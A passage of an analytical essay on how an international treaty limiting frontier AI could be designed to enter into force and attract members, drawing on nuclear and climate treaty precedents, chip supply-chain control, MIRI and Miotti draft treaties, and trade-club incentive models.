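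Experiments in which groups play for small sums are weak evidence of how governments behave, but governments do object to unequal burdens. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that set limits for industrialised countries and none for developing ones. An AI treaty that let a capable state stay out would probably face the same objection, as well as the concern that this state might win the AI race.

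Another reason small countries may want a high threshold is that it makes them less likely to be bound while large countries stay free. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate talks, found that small countries with little bargaining power favoured large membership requirements.

### Five treaties and their thresholds

Negotiators have used at least three kinds of threshold: a plain number of states, a share of the activity they want to limit, and a list of named states. Many treaties combine them.

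| Treaty | What it needed to enter into force | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |
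| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |

A long list of required states can block a treaty for decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. All 44 took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so the list was meant to cover every country that might plausibly build a bomb. India objected at the time to a clause that made its consent necessary, and it never signed. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it still isn't in force thirty years after it opened for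 signature. The rule has protected the early joiners from being bound alone, but it has also denied them the binding ban they wanted.

The Kyoto Protocol had no list, but its emissions condition came to work like one. The United States accounted for 36.1% of the relevant emissions and Russia for 17.4%. After the United States rejected the treaty in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries accounted for 63.9%, or 46.5% without Russia. That lower share wasn't enough to bring the treaty into force, so Russia could decide whether it took effect. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and many observers thought the two decisions were linked. The United States had no veto, so the treaty went ahead without the largest emitter, and its members took on limits that their biggest competitor had refused.

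The Paris Agreement took effect less than seven months after it opened for signature. The United States and China, which together produced about 38% of global emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016, so neither had to go first. But each country sets its own target under the agreement and has no legal duty to meet it, so joining early committed a country to little. An entry threshold protects members only until the treaty takes effect, and the agreement stayed in force when the United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026.

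The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three states that had to ratify it before it could take effect, and all three had nuclear weapons and could keep them. The other two nuclear powers, France and China, did not join until 1992. If the treaty had also required their ratifications, it might have taken 24 years to enter into force instead of less than two.

The main trade-off is that a higher threshold gives early joiners more protection but also lets more states block the treaty. For AI, the right balance depends partly on how the harm arises. If one reckless project is enough to ruin the outcome for everyone, a treaty that leaves out a capable state would achieve little, so little is lost by letting that state block it. If restraint by the leading states buys time, more is lost when a holdout blocks the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and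 China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. If ten capable states had to join before the treaty took effect, one refusal could forfeit those years.

A state whose ratification is required can also demand a reward for ratifying, as Russia may have done. In the ten-country example, each country gains 40.5 from the full treaty, so each could ask for a large payment, making the veto power expensive even if nobody uses it.

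### If nobody knows where the danger starts

Sometimes a threshold exists in nature rather than in a treaty. If a disaster is certain below a known level of effort and avoidable above it, countries have a clear target, and each can see what it would lose if they fell short. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate in this situation.

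In one experiment, students played in groups of ten, and each player could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed gave each player €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions before deciding how much to contribute, but the pledges weren't binding.

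If the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can avoid losing €15 by also giving 15 chips, which cost €6. So when everyone expects an equal split, each player does best by giving their share. Most groups facing this known threshold avoided the loss. Groups cooperated about as much when the size of the loss was uncertain, somewhere between €10 and €20.

In other groups, the players knew only that the danger point lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. Once the group had given 100, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to each player, plus the usual €0.05, or €2 to the whole group. A chip cost the player who gave it only €1 once the cheap ones were gone, so the group would have done best to contribute everything. But each player alone did better to hold back, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma again, and cooperation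 collapsed.

In a later experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that reducing uncertainty helps only once the uncertainty falls below a certain size. With the payoffs above, a player gains from giving another €1 chip only if the possible danger points span less than about 16 chips. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be scientific progress, but it wouldn't change what a selfish player should do.

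AI is much closer to the uncertain case. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they propose a low ceiling. Expert estimates of the danger also vary widely. The experiments suggest that not knowing how much more development is safe harms cooperation more than disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be. When the limit is unknown, each government can tell itself that one more training run probably won't cross it.

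A minimum participation rule can partly make up for this, because it creates a threshold that everyone can see. A government that doesn't know how many operations are too many can still know that its ratification is the last one needed. The students had no such rule and were free to break their pledges. But a legal threshold is weaker than a natural one in one respect, because governments can renegotiate it.

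Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, described in Time in 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree now to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control. A state could join early without giving up anything at first. But members would later have to agree that AI had reached that point, at a time when the race was closest and each had the most to gain from denying it.

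### What the AI drafts say

AI treaty proposals focus far more on what members must do than on when their duties begin. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) does include an entry clause, under which the treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification and any state that ratified later would be bound after 30 days. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as MIRI's ceiling for new training.

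With that clause, any two states could bring the treaty into force. The United States and China would be close to an ideal pair, but Norway and Kenya could also do it, and the third state to join would then be bound within a month, whether or not any leading developer had joined. The clause gives no state a veto and offers early joiners almost no protection. The ban would also start before an international inspectorate exists, because Miotti's draft leaves the enforcing agency to later negotiations among the members.

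*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI leaders, has no clause on how many states, or which ones, must ratify it. It counts several deadlines from its entry into force but doesn't define when that happens. The Vienna Convention's default rule would then apply, so any state that took part in the talks could block the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, since the introduction describes the draft as illustrative and says its writers are not experts in international law.

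The later draft by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China the first members of the council that governs the agreement, with other states to be added. Such an agreement seems unlikely to start without both, so in effect it has a list of two required members. This protects each from being bound without the other and gives no third country a veto. It offers less to a country such as the Netherlands, which might have to give up exports without a say in the terms.

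### What happens during the wait

A minimum participation rule leaves every state free to keep developing AI until the threshold is met. For most treaties, a delay of a few years makes the problem somewhat worse, but in an AI race the leader may win in that time. A state that expects to pull ahead therefore has a reason to negotiate slowly.

Waiting also weakens a fixed ceiling. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 20 months to enter into force. If algorithms keep improving at the pace Scher and colleagues cite, after that long a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow developers to train models that would have needed about six times as much computation at the start. Over the seven years Kyoto took, the factor would be more than 2,000. Miotti's draft states that its thresholds will have to come down, but schedules the first review for a year after entry into force. Scher and colleagues add that in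 the meantime AI hardware will spread and governments may build secret facilities, which would make an agreement harder to monitor.

The drafts also differ in how they treat models finished before the treaty takes effect. MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models, so a developer could rush to finish the largest possible one before the deadline. The treaty would then lock in the lead of a state that had raced until the last day over one that had held back voluntarily. Miotti's draft bans possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, so rushing would bring no lasting advantage. But members would also have to give up many of the models they already use, which would make ratifying a much larger sacrifice. Another option would be to set an earlier cut-off date, such as the day the treaty opened for signature, and ban any larger model trained after it.

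Meeting the threshold also does not show that the members are complying. The annotated draft gives each member 120 days after entry into force to find its large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. During those four months, a compliant state would already be bound while its rivals' chips were still largely uncounted.

Some of that work could begin before a treaty takes effect. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission still built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. Scher and colleagues likewise want governments to use intelligence and voluntary information-sharing to locate the large clusters before the agreement they propose takes effect. A government deciding whether to provide the last ratification would then know more about what its rivals had, and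 its rivals would have had less time to hide it.

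## Why do proposals insist on the countries that control AI chips?

The effect of an AI treaty depends more on which states ratify it than on how many do. A few members that control the supply of AI chips could restrain one another and slow down everyone else, but even a hundred members without chips would do little to restrain AI development.

Chips are also the easiest part of AI development to find and count. People can copy algorithms and data in secret, but Scher and colleagues note that frontier training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a cluster of 100,000 needs transmission lines visible in satellite images.

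### Who holds each step of the supply chain

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory prints in layers on silicon. For the most advanced chips, the factory needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. Another manufacturer supplies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. The finished chips go into data centres.

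| Step | Main companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC, with about 90% of the market | Taiwan |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Large data centres | Various | United States and China lead |

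The market share figure comes from Scher and colleagues (2025), who add that most AI chips came from one generation of TSMC's technology, which probably only two or three plants could produce. China had its own supply chain, which made some notable AI chips but remained much less advanced.

A country that wanted to make its own advanced chips would have to reproduce every step of production, so a coalition could in principle block it by controlling a single step. But some suppliers could undermine an agreement sooner than others. If Taiwan stayed outside, TSMC could keep selling processors to anyone, using machines it already owns. If the Netherlands stayed outside, ASML could sell machines to other outsiders, but those buyers would probably need years to build working factories around them.

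### What MIRI's agreement would do with that control

In MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy and pays the regular budget. The council makes new decisions only by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. A training run large enough to need monitoring also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

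The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls Taiwan and the Netherlands key players, but the draft doesn't promise either a seat on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may later admit states with particular leverage over AI development. Until then, it could invite a supplier country to its discussions but wouldn't have to give it a vote.

Each member would register every cluster above the size limit, listing the location, type and number of its chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Companies could keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is if inspectors could monitor it. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

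The rules on sales treat chips and the machines that make them differently:

| | Sale to another member | Sale to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, then tracked | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the whole Executive Council | Normally refused |

Scher and colleagues are stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Without the stricter rules, a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

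These rules would reverse part of American policy. In October 2022 the United States blocked Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips, including the H100, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. Under MIRI's draft, China could normally buy such chips once it joined. The United States would give up much of its ability to hold China back in exchange for seeing how China used the chips. It would keep its veto over sales of chip-making equipment to China, and China would gain the same veto over sales to American factories.

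### How denying chips protects an early joiner

A state that stops early is safer if outsiders need a long time to overtake it. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the ceiling they propose, 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column extends their figures to a training run a hundred times as large.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
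|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |

At 2025 prices, 1,000 of these chips cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford, so denying new chips can't reliably stop an outsider from passing the treaty's ceiling. The ceiling is deliberately low, though, and Scher and colleagues don't expect models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be dangerous. Denial can still make much larger runs very slow. If one run took an outsider three years, members would have time to find the project and respond, and the hardware might be obsolete before the run finished.

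An outsider with few chips would also find it expensive to run the advanced models it already had. It could rent computing power inside member states, but the same inspectors would monitor those chips. If renting still proved too risky, members could also ban it.

Export controls protect early joiners less well against countries that already have many chips. Refusing new chips to a country with 100,000 of them would do little to stop its next training run. The MIRI team therefore considers it vital that every country with a very large stock joins, whether or not it makes chips.

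### An entry rule measured in compute

The Montreal and Kyoto treaties could enter into force only after enough states had ratified them and ratifiers accounted for a set share of consumption or emissions. An AI treaty could likewise require its ratifiers to hold, say, 80% of the world's AI compute. Any state with more than 20% could block it, because the others together would have less than 80%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, since neither of MIRI's drafts contains such a rule, and Miotti's doesn't either.

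The rule's effect would depend on each country's share of compute, which is hard to measure. The United States and China lead, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That uncertainty alone could change estimates of China's share considerably. The shares in the table below are invented and only show how the rule works. In every row, "others" means several countries with less than 20% each.

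| US / China / others | Which states could block it alone? | Could it start with only the US and China? | Could it start without China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 15 / 15 | United States | Yes, with 85% | Yes, with 85% |
| 60 / 25 / 15 | United States and China | Yes, with 85% | No, only 75% |
| 45 / 25 / 30 | United States and China | No, only 70% | No, only 75% |

In the first row, the rule fails to protect the United States. If the United States ratified early, other countries could bring the treaty into force while China continued to build. Raising the threshold to 90% would give China a veto, but the United States and China have only 85% between them, so they would also need other countries to join. Naming both countries is a simpler way to ensure that neither is bound without the other.

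The United States is very likely to have a veto under an 80% rule. Whether China has one depends on its actual share of compute and on what counts as Chinese compute. An American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates could count towards either country's share. MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for the chips on its territory, which suggests counting by location. But a country could then gain influence over the treaty by hosting foreign companies' chips.

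A state just short of a veto would also have a reason to buy more chips. Kyoto avoided a similar problem by using emissions from 1990, years before states signed, and an AI treaty could likewise use compute on a fixed past date. But those figures would soon be outdated. If the world's compute doubled every year, the compute counted on that date would be only an eighth of the total after three years.

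The rule also requires a count of the world's chips before the treaty takes effect, but under MIRI's draft members don't have to register their clusters until 120 days afterwards. Governments would have to agree on an earlier count or rely on estimates from intelligence agencies. A government would have reason to dispute an estimate that denied it a veto.

Even if compute were counted perfectly, a treaty could reach its threshold of 80% of compute without suppliers like the Netherlands or Taiwan, because compute measures the chips a country has, not the chips it can make. A second condition requiring 80% of advanced chip fabrication would give Taiwan a veto, since TSMC has about 90% of that market. But Taiwan probably couldn't ratify the treaty in the ordinary way, so the condition might never be met.

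### What suppliers would lose

Supplier countries that join would lose their chip sales to countries outside the agreement, so the size of the loss depends on who has already joined. Suppose a company makes half its sales in the United States and allied countries, 30% in China and 20% elsewhere. It could lose half its sales if its government joined a coalition of the United States and its allies without China, but only 20% if China was already a member. Supplier countries therefore have their own first-mover problem, which is much smaller once both the United States and China have joined.

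MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better AI chips and chipmaking methods, because more efficient chips would make a secret data centre easier to hide. These research limits could cost suppliers more than the lost exports, since Nvidia, TSMC and ASML all make money by improving on their last product. The draft would also let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world produced each year. Scher and colleagues reply that their agreement would let production continue for safe uses, and that members could have chosen to ban new AI chips altogether.

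Both great powers could also put pressure on suppliers. Washington can offer or withhold cooperation on technology, and China can do the same with materials. The Straits Times' *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* reports that China mines about 70% of key rare earths. ASML may give the Netherlands bargaining power, but Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe's lack of a coherent semiconductor policy weakens its position. If the United States and China asked for the same thing, suppliers would find the pressure from each harder to resist, but they would no longer have to choose between the two.

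### How Taiwan could take part

Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and Beijing claims it as part of China. Taiwan would be very unlikely to become an ordinary member of a treaty with China at its centre.

Scher and colleagues suggest modeling AI inspections in Taiwan on the nuclear inspections there. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about AI and open its chip factories to inspectors.

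That would solve the inspection problem, but the arrangement would also need an exception to the rules on sales. MIRI's draft, read literally, would treat Taiwan as an outsider, so members would normally refuse to sell it chip-making equipment or even the chips TSMC had made. If the arrangement treated Taiwan as a member, the sale of a new ASML machine to TSMC would need China's consent.

Taiwan also has a security interest that the nuclear precedent doesn't cover. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes Taiwan's chip industry as a "silicon shield", because the United States needs the chips and so has a strong interest in defending the island. A treaty that limited chip production and gave Beijing a say over TSMC's equipment could weaken that shield. Taiwan might well ask for a security guarantee in return, which China would almost certainly oppose.

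### How long could control of chips last?

China is the hardest case because it is trying to copy every step of the supply chain. The MIRI team says China's progress is slow, but its plan for denying chips to outsiders assumes that China has joined. If China stayed out, the coalition would face a country with its own chip designers and factories, and a large stock of chips.

American export controls offer some evidence of what would happen. Four years after they began, Finke puts the American lead at only around seven months, and Mint reports that some Chinese models perform on a par with leading American ones. So the controls haven't kept China far behind, though tighter ones might have slowed it more. Smugglers brought in many chips, and in December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, reversing Biden's policy. By November 2026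 he had reportedly ordered a crackdown on illegal transfers, according to NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*.

A domestic supply chain would also make it easier for China to leave the agreement after joining, because it would not lose its supply of new chips as a country that depends on TSMC would. And because the draft restricts research into chip-making, China might have to accept that its factories would stay behind Taiwan's for as long as the agreement lasted. Beijing could reasonably prefer to finish building its chip industry before negotiating.

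Chips that outsiders already own are a different problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. They also expect old chips to become less of a concern as they wear out or become obsolete.

But better algorithms make the remaining chips more useful. The table below shows this for a hypothetical country outside the agreement that can't get new chips and whose existing chips each last five years, with a fifth of them failing every year. It gives the country's effective computing power, relative to what it had when its supply stopped, if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, or if progress slowed to 1.5-fold a year.

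| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Effective power, threefold progress | Effective power, 1.5-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 60% | 5.4 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 40% | 10.8 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 20% | 16.2 | 1.0 |

If the outsider began with a tenth of the computing power it needed for a dangerous system, it would have enough within three years at the faster rate, but never at the slower one. Controlling chips without restricting research might therefore delay such a system by only a few years. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft restricts both. They hope that a research ban in the countries with most of the researchers would slow progress everywhere. If it didn't, the technical body could immediately lower the limits on training and on unmonitored clusters, and the Council would have up to thirty days to approve the change.

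Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could leave the limits out of date with very little warning, and a small team could make that discovery without many chips.

Denying chips to a country with no chip industry and few chips would probably work for several years, and for longer if the research ban held. Denial is already weak against China and will probably get weaker. It is most useful to a coalition that China has joined, and it will become less useful the longer the United States and China wait to form one.

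### The chip coalition that already exists

The United States has already brought many of the suppliers together, for a different purpose. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel joined at the start, according to The Straits Times. The Netherlands attended but did not join until June 2026, when the European Commission also joined, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains*. Elcano Royal Institute lists Taiwan as a guest.

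Pax Silica includes the home countries of Nvidia, ASML and the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and has a link to Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Apart from China, it includes nearly all the countries that MIRI's plan needs most. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

Pax Silica's members, however, have promised to build AI faster. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to promote regulation that supports innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

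A smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The announcement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early coverage based on the Financial Times put the number at nine. NDTV reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign a week later.

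The declaration calls economic security "fundamental to national security" and commits its signatories to protecting sensitive technologies together. It proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and security and resilience. None of the groups is explicitly about limiting AI development. Some of the work could still help a future treaty, since the signatories plan to jointly list critical technologies and share information about weak points in the supply chain.

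The State Department has said that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, but the Chinese government doesn't seem reassured. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked about the November declaration, said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

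MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement it proposes to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. Those rivals cooperated because they faced a common enemy, which in MIRI's plan would be superintelligence. Pax Silica is closer to CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries kept semiconductors and other technology from the Communist bloc.

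The two aims are sometimes compatible. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed both the September call for control of frontier models and the San Francisco Declaration, although neither required much of them. But the same export controls would give China very different incentives under MIRI's draft than under Pax Silica. MIRI's draft would let China buy chips if it accepted limits and inspections. Pax Silica's announced aims include no such exchange, so the controls give China a reason to speed up its own chip production but no reason to slow its AI development.

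## Can joining be made worth more than staying out?

Access to chips is only one of the things that members of an AI treaty could offer or withhold. They could also keep other benefits for themselves and find other ways to make staying out costly. A state then gains by joining if

cost of restraint < benefit reserved for members + penalty on outsiders

The net loss from restraint is what the state gives up, minus the value of the extra safety its own restraint brings. The safety other members provide isn't in the inequality, because the state gets it whether it joins or not.

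In the ten-country example, a country that left a treaty of *k* members gained (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2, or 1.5 in a treaty of four, 12 in a treaty of seven and 31.5 in a treaty of ten. Suppose members share a benefit worth 5 to each, and each outsider suffers a penalty of 7. Together these incentives total 12, just enough to keep seven countries in the treaty, where only three would have stayed without them. Keeping all ten would take incentives worth 31.5, nearly two-thirds of the 50 that each country gets from the full treaty.

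Trade gives members something to withdraw besides their own restraint.

### A club with a tariff

The best-known design of this kind comes from climate policy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) describes a group of countries that each keep their domestic price on carbon dioxide emissions above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to get countries to join, so it doesn't need to match the carbon emitted in making each product.

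Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, using four minimum prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. In one case, the minimum price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States has to decide whether to join. The table shows what it would gain or lose each year, in billions of 2011 dollars.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Difference made by joining |
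|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff would cost the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stayed out. But most of the added incentive to join comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain as a member by taxing imports from countries still outside. That gain shrinks as other countries join and disappears once all have joined, leaving only the threat of the tariff to keep members in.

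How large a tariff the club needs depends on how much it demands:

| Minimum carbon price | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins once the tariff is about 2% |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains once the tariff is about 5% |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

The strictest club fails because the cost of joining rises much faster than the penalty for staying out. Moving from the $25 club to the $100 club raises the required cut in emissions from 18% to 72%. In the model, a member's cost rises with the square of the cut, so it becomes sixteen times as large, while a given tariff hurts an outsider no more than before. Many regions therefore prefer to pay the tariff, which does less damage when fewer members impose it. At some intermediate tariff rates, the $100 club achieves less than the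 $50 club.

An AI treaty that required testing and incident reports might resemble the $25 club, in which a small penalty is enough to get countries to join. A halt like the one MIRI proposes is closer to the $100 club, or well beyond it.

Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example, not a proposal ready for negotiation. He assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that each country maximises its national income. He also leaves out the possibility of a sudden catastrophe, which is what most worries supporters of an AI treaty, though he thinks it might make a coalition less stable.

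### What the Montreal Protocol offered and threatened

The Montreal Protocol used both a penalty and a reward. Its members agreed to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members a year after the treaty took effect, and later to stop selling to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions only by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

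Poorer members had an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the added expense of replacing the chemicals. They planned to spend $160 million in the first three years, and up to $80 million more if other countries, mainly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

That timing suggests the fund mattered to both countries. The effect of the trade restrictions is harder to judge. By 2010 the treaty had 196 parties, so its members had hardly anyone left to use the restrictions against. Perhaps the threat worked, or perhaps few countries wanted to stay out anyway. Barrett gives the trade rules some of the credit, but Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, put more weight on the American company Du Pont, the largest producer of the chemicals. Du Pont had developed a new technology that made giving them up profitable.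 Frontier AI has no such substitute. Narrower AI systems could replace some of its uses, but a government that wants a decisive lead over its rivals wouldn't accept them instead.

Evidence from other treaties also favours trade incentives. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. The provisions may not be the cause, since governments may be more willing to accept strong enforcement in treaties they already intend to keep.

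### When each new member attracts the next

A country that joins an agreement sometimes makes joining more attractive for the others. If this effect is strong enough, a few countries can lead all the rest to join, which economists call tipping.

Heal and Kunreuther give the example of unleaded petrol. The United States adopted it first, finding a replacement for lead and working out how to modify car engines. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars in America, so they had to change their engines too. By the time other countries considered a switch, they had little left to pay for except changes to their refineries.

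They also offer a simple model with ten countries. Joining a treaty is worth 1 for each other country that has joined. Staying out is worth 0.91 to country 1, 1.82 to country 2, and so on up to 9.1 for country 10. At the start nobody has joined, so joining is worth nothing and everyone stays out.

If country 10 joins first, country 1 can get 1 by joining or 0.91 by staying out, so it joins. Country 2 then compares 2 with 1.82 and joins as well, and so on until all ten are in. If country 5 goes first instead, countries 1 to 4 follow, but country 6 compares 5 with 5.46 and stays out. So only country 10, which has the most to lose, can bring in all the others by going first.

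That country also has a reason to leave after joining. In Heal and Kunreuther's own numbers, country 10 gets 9 as a member and 9.1 outside, although they describe full membership as an equilibrium. If country 10 left, country 9 would do better to leave too, then country 8, and so on until the treaty had no members. A reward slightly larger than 0.1 for country 10 would prevent this.

A treaty can reach a tipping point, after which the remaining countries have reason to join, if three conditions hold. As membership grows, a country must lose less by joining, its loss from staying out must not shrink, and at some point it must lose more by staying out than by joining. Trade penalties can meet these conditions, because each new member is one more country that imposes them.

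Suppose joining leaves each of ten countries 4.5 worse off, after counting the safety its own restraint provides, and every member imposes a loss of 1 on every outsider. With four members, an outsider loses only 4, so it stays out. With five members, it loses 5, so it joins, and the other four outsiders soon follow. But the penalty gives the first country no reason to join, because there are no members yet to impose it. The first five would need another reason, such as a strong fear of AI or a rule that binds none of them until all five have ratified.

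AI only partly meets the conditions for tipping. As more countries join, a member's companies face fewer unregulated competitors, and a country that stays out loses access to more markets. But each leading state that stops makes the race easier for the others to win. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, when a leader that was well ahead paused, the laggard's chance of winning roughly tripled. Membership might therefore spread quickly among countries that have no chance of winning, without extending to the countries that could win.

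Heal and Kunreuther point out that the European Union adopted climate policies and urged others to do the same, but the rest of the world didn't follow. They conclude that Europe alone can't tip the rest of the world into following, although its subsidies helped make wind and solar power cheaper for everyone.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues apply trade incentives to AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries that enforced them on their own companies. To be certified, a country might, for example, have to license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP instead of licensing them.

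*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell uncertified countries chips and other inputs for building AI. The summary suggests that a few major countries could start the scheme and let their trade policies draw in the rest.

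The plan is based on practice in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The American regulator can then bar airlines whose home countries fall short. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries with poor oversight.

Countries that agree to punish an outsider often hope that others will do the punishing. Trager and colleagues therefore propose making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with outsiders would lose access to other members' markets.

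This makes the club stronger, but it also makes a large economy's departure more dangerous. A country that sells 30% of its exports to members and 25% to outsiders would choose the members if it had to pick. If a big economy that buys 10% of its exports then left the club, the country would be selling 20% to members and 35% to outsiders, so it would have a reason to leave as well. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade like this.

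There is some encouragement in the record of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations reportedly rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Neither banking rules nor airline inspections require a country to give up a technology that might decide its place in the world.

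The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and think military limits would take longer to negotiate. But a government could be certified while its military kept racing to develop AI. Customs officers would also have trouble enforcing the import ban, since a car looks the same whichever country's AI helped design it.

### What MIRI would offer and withhold

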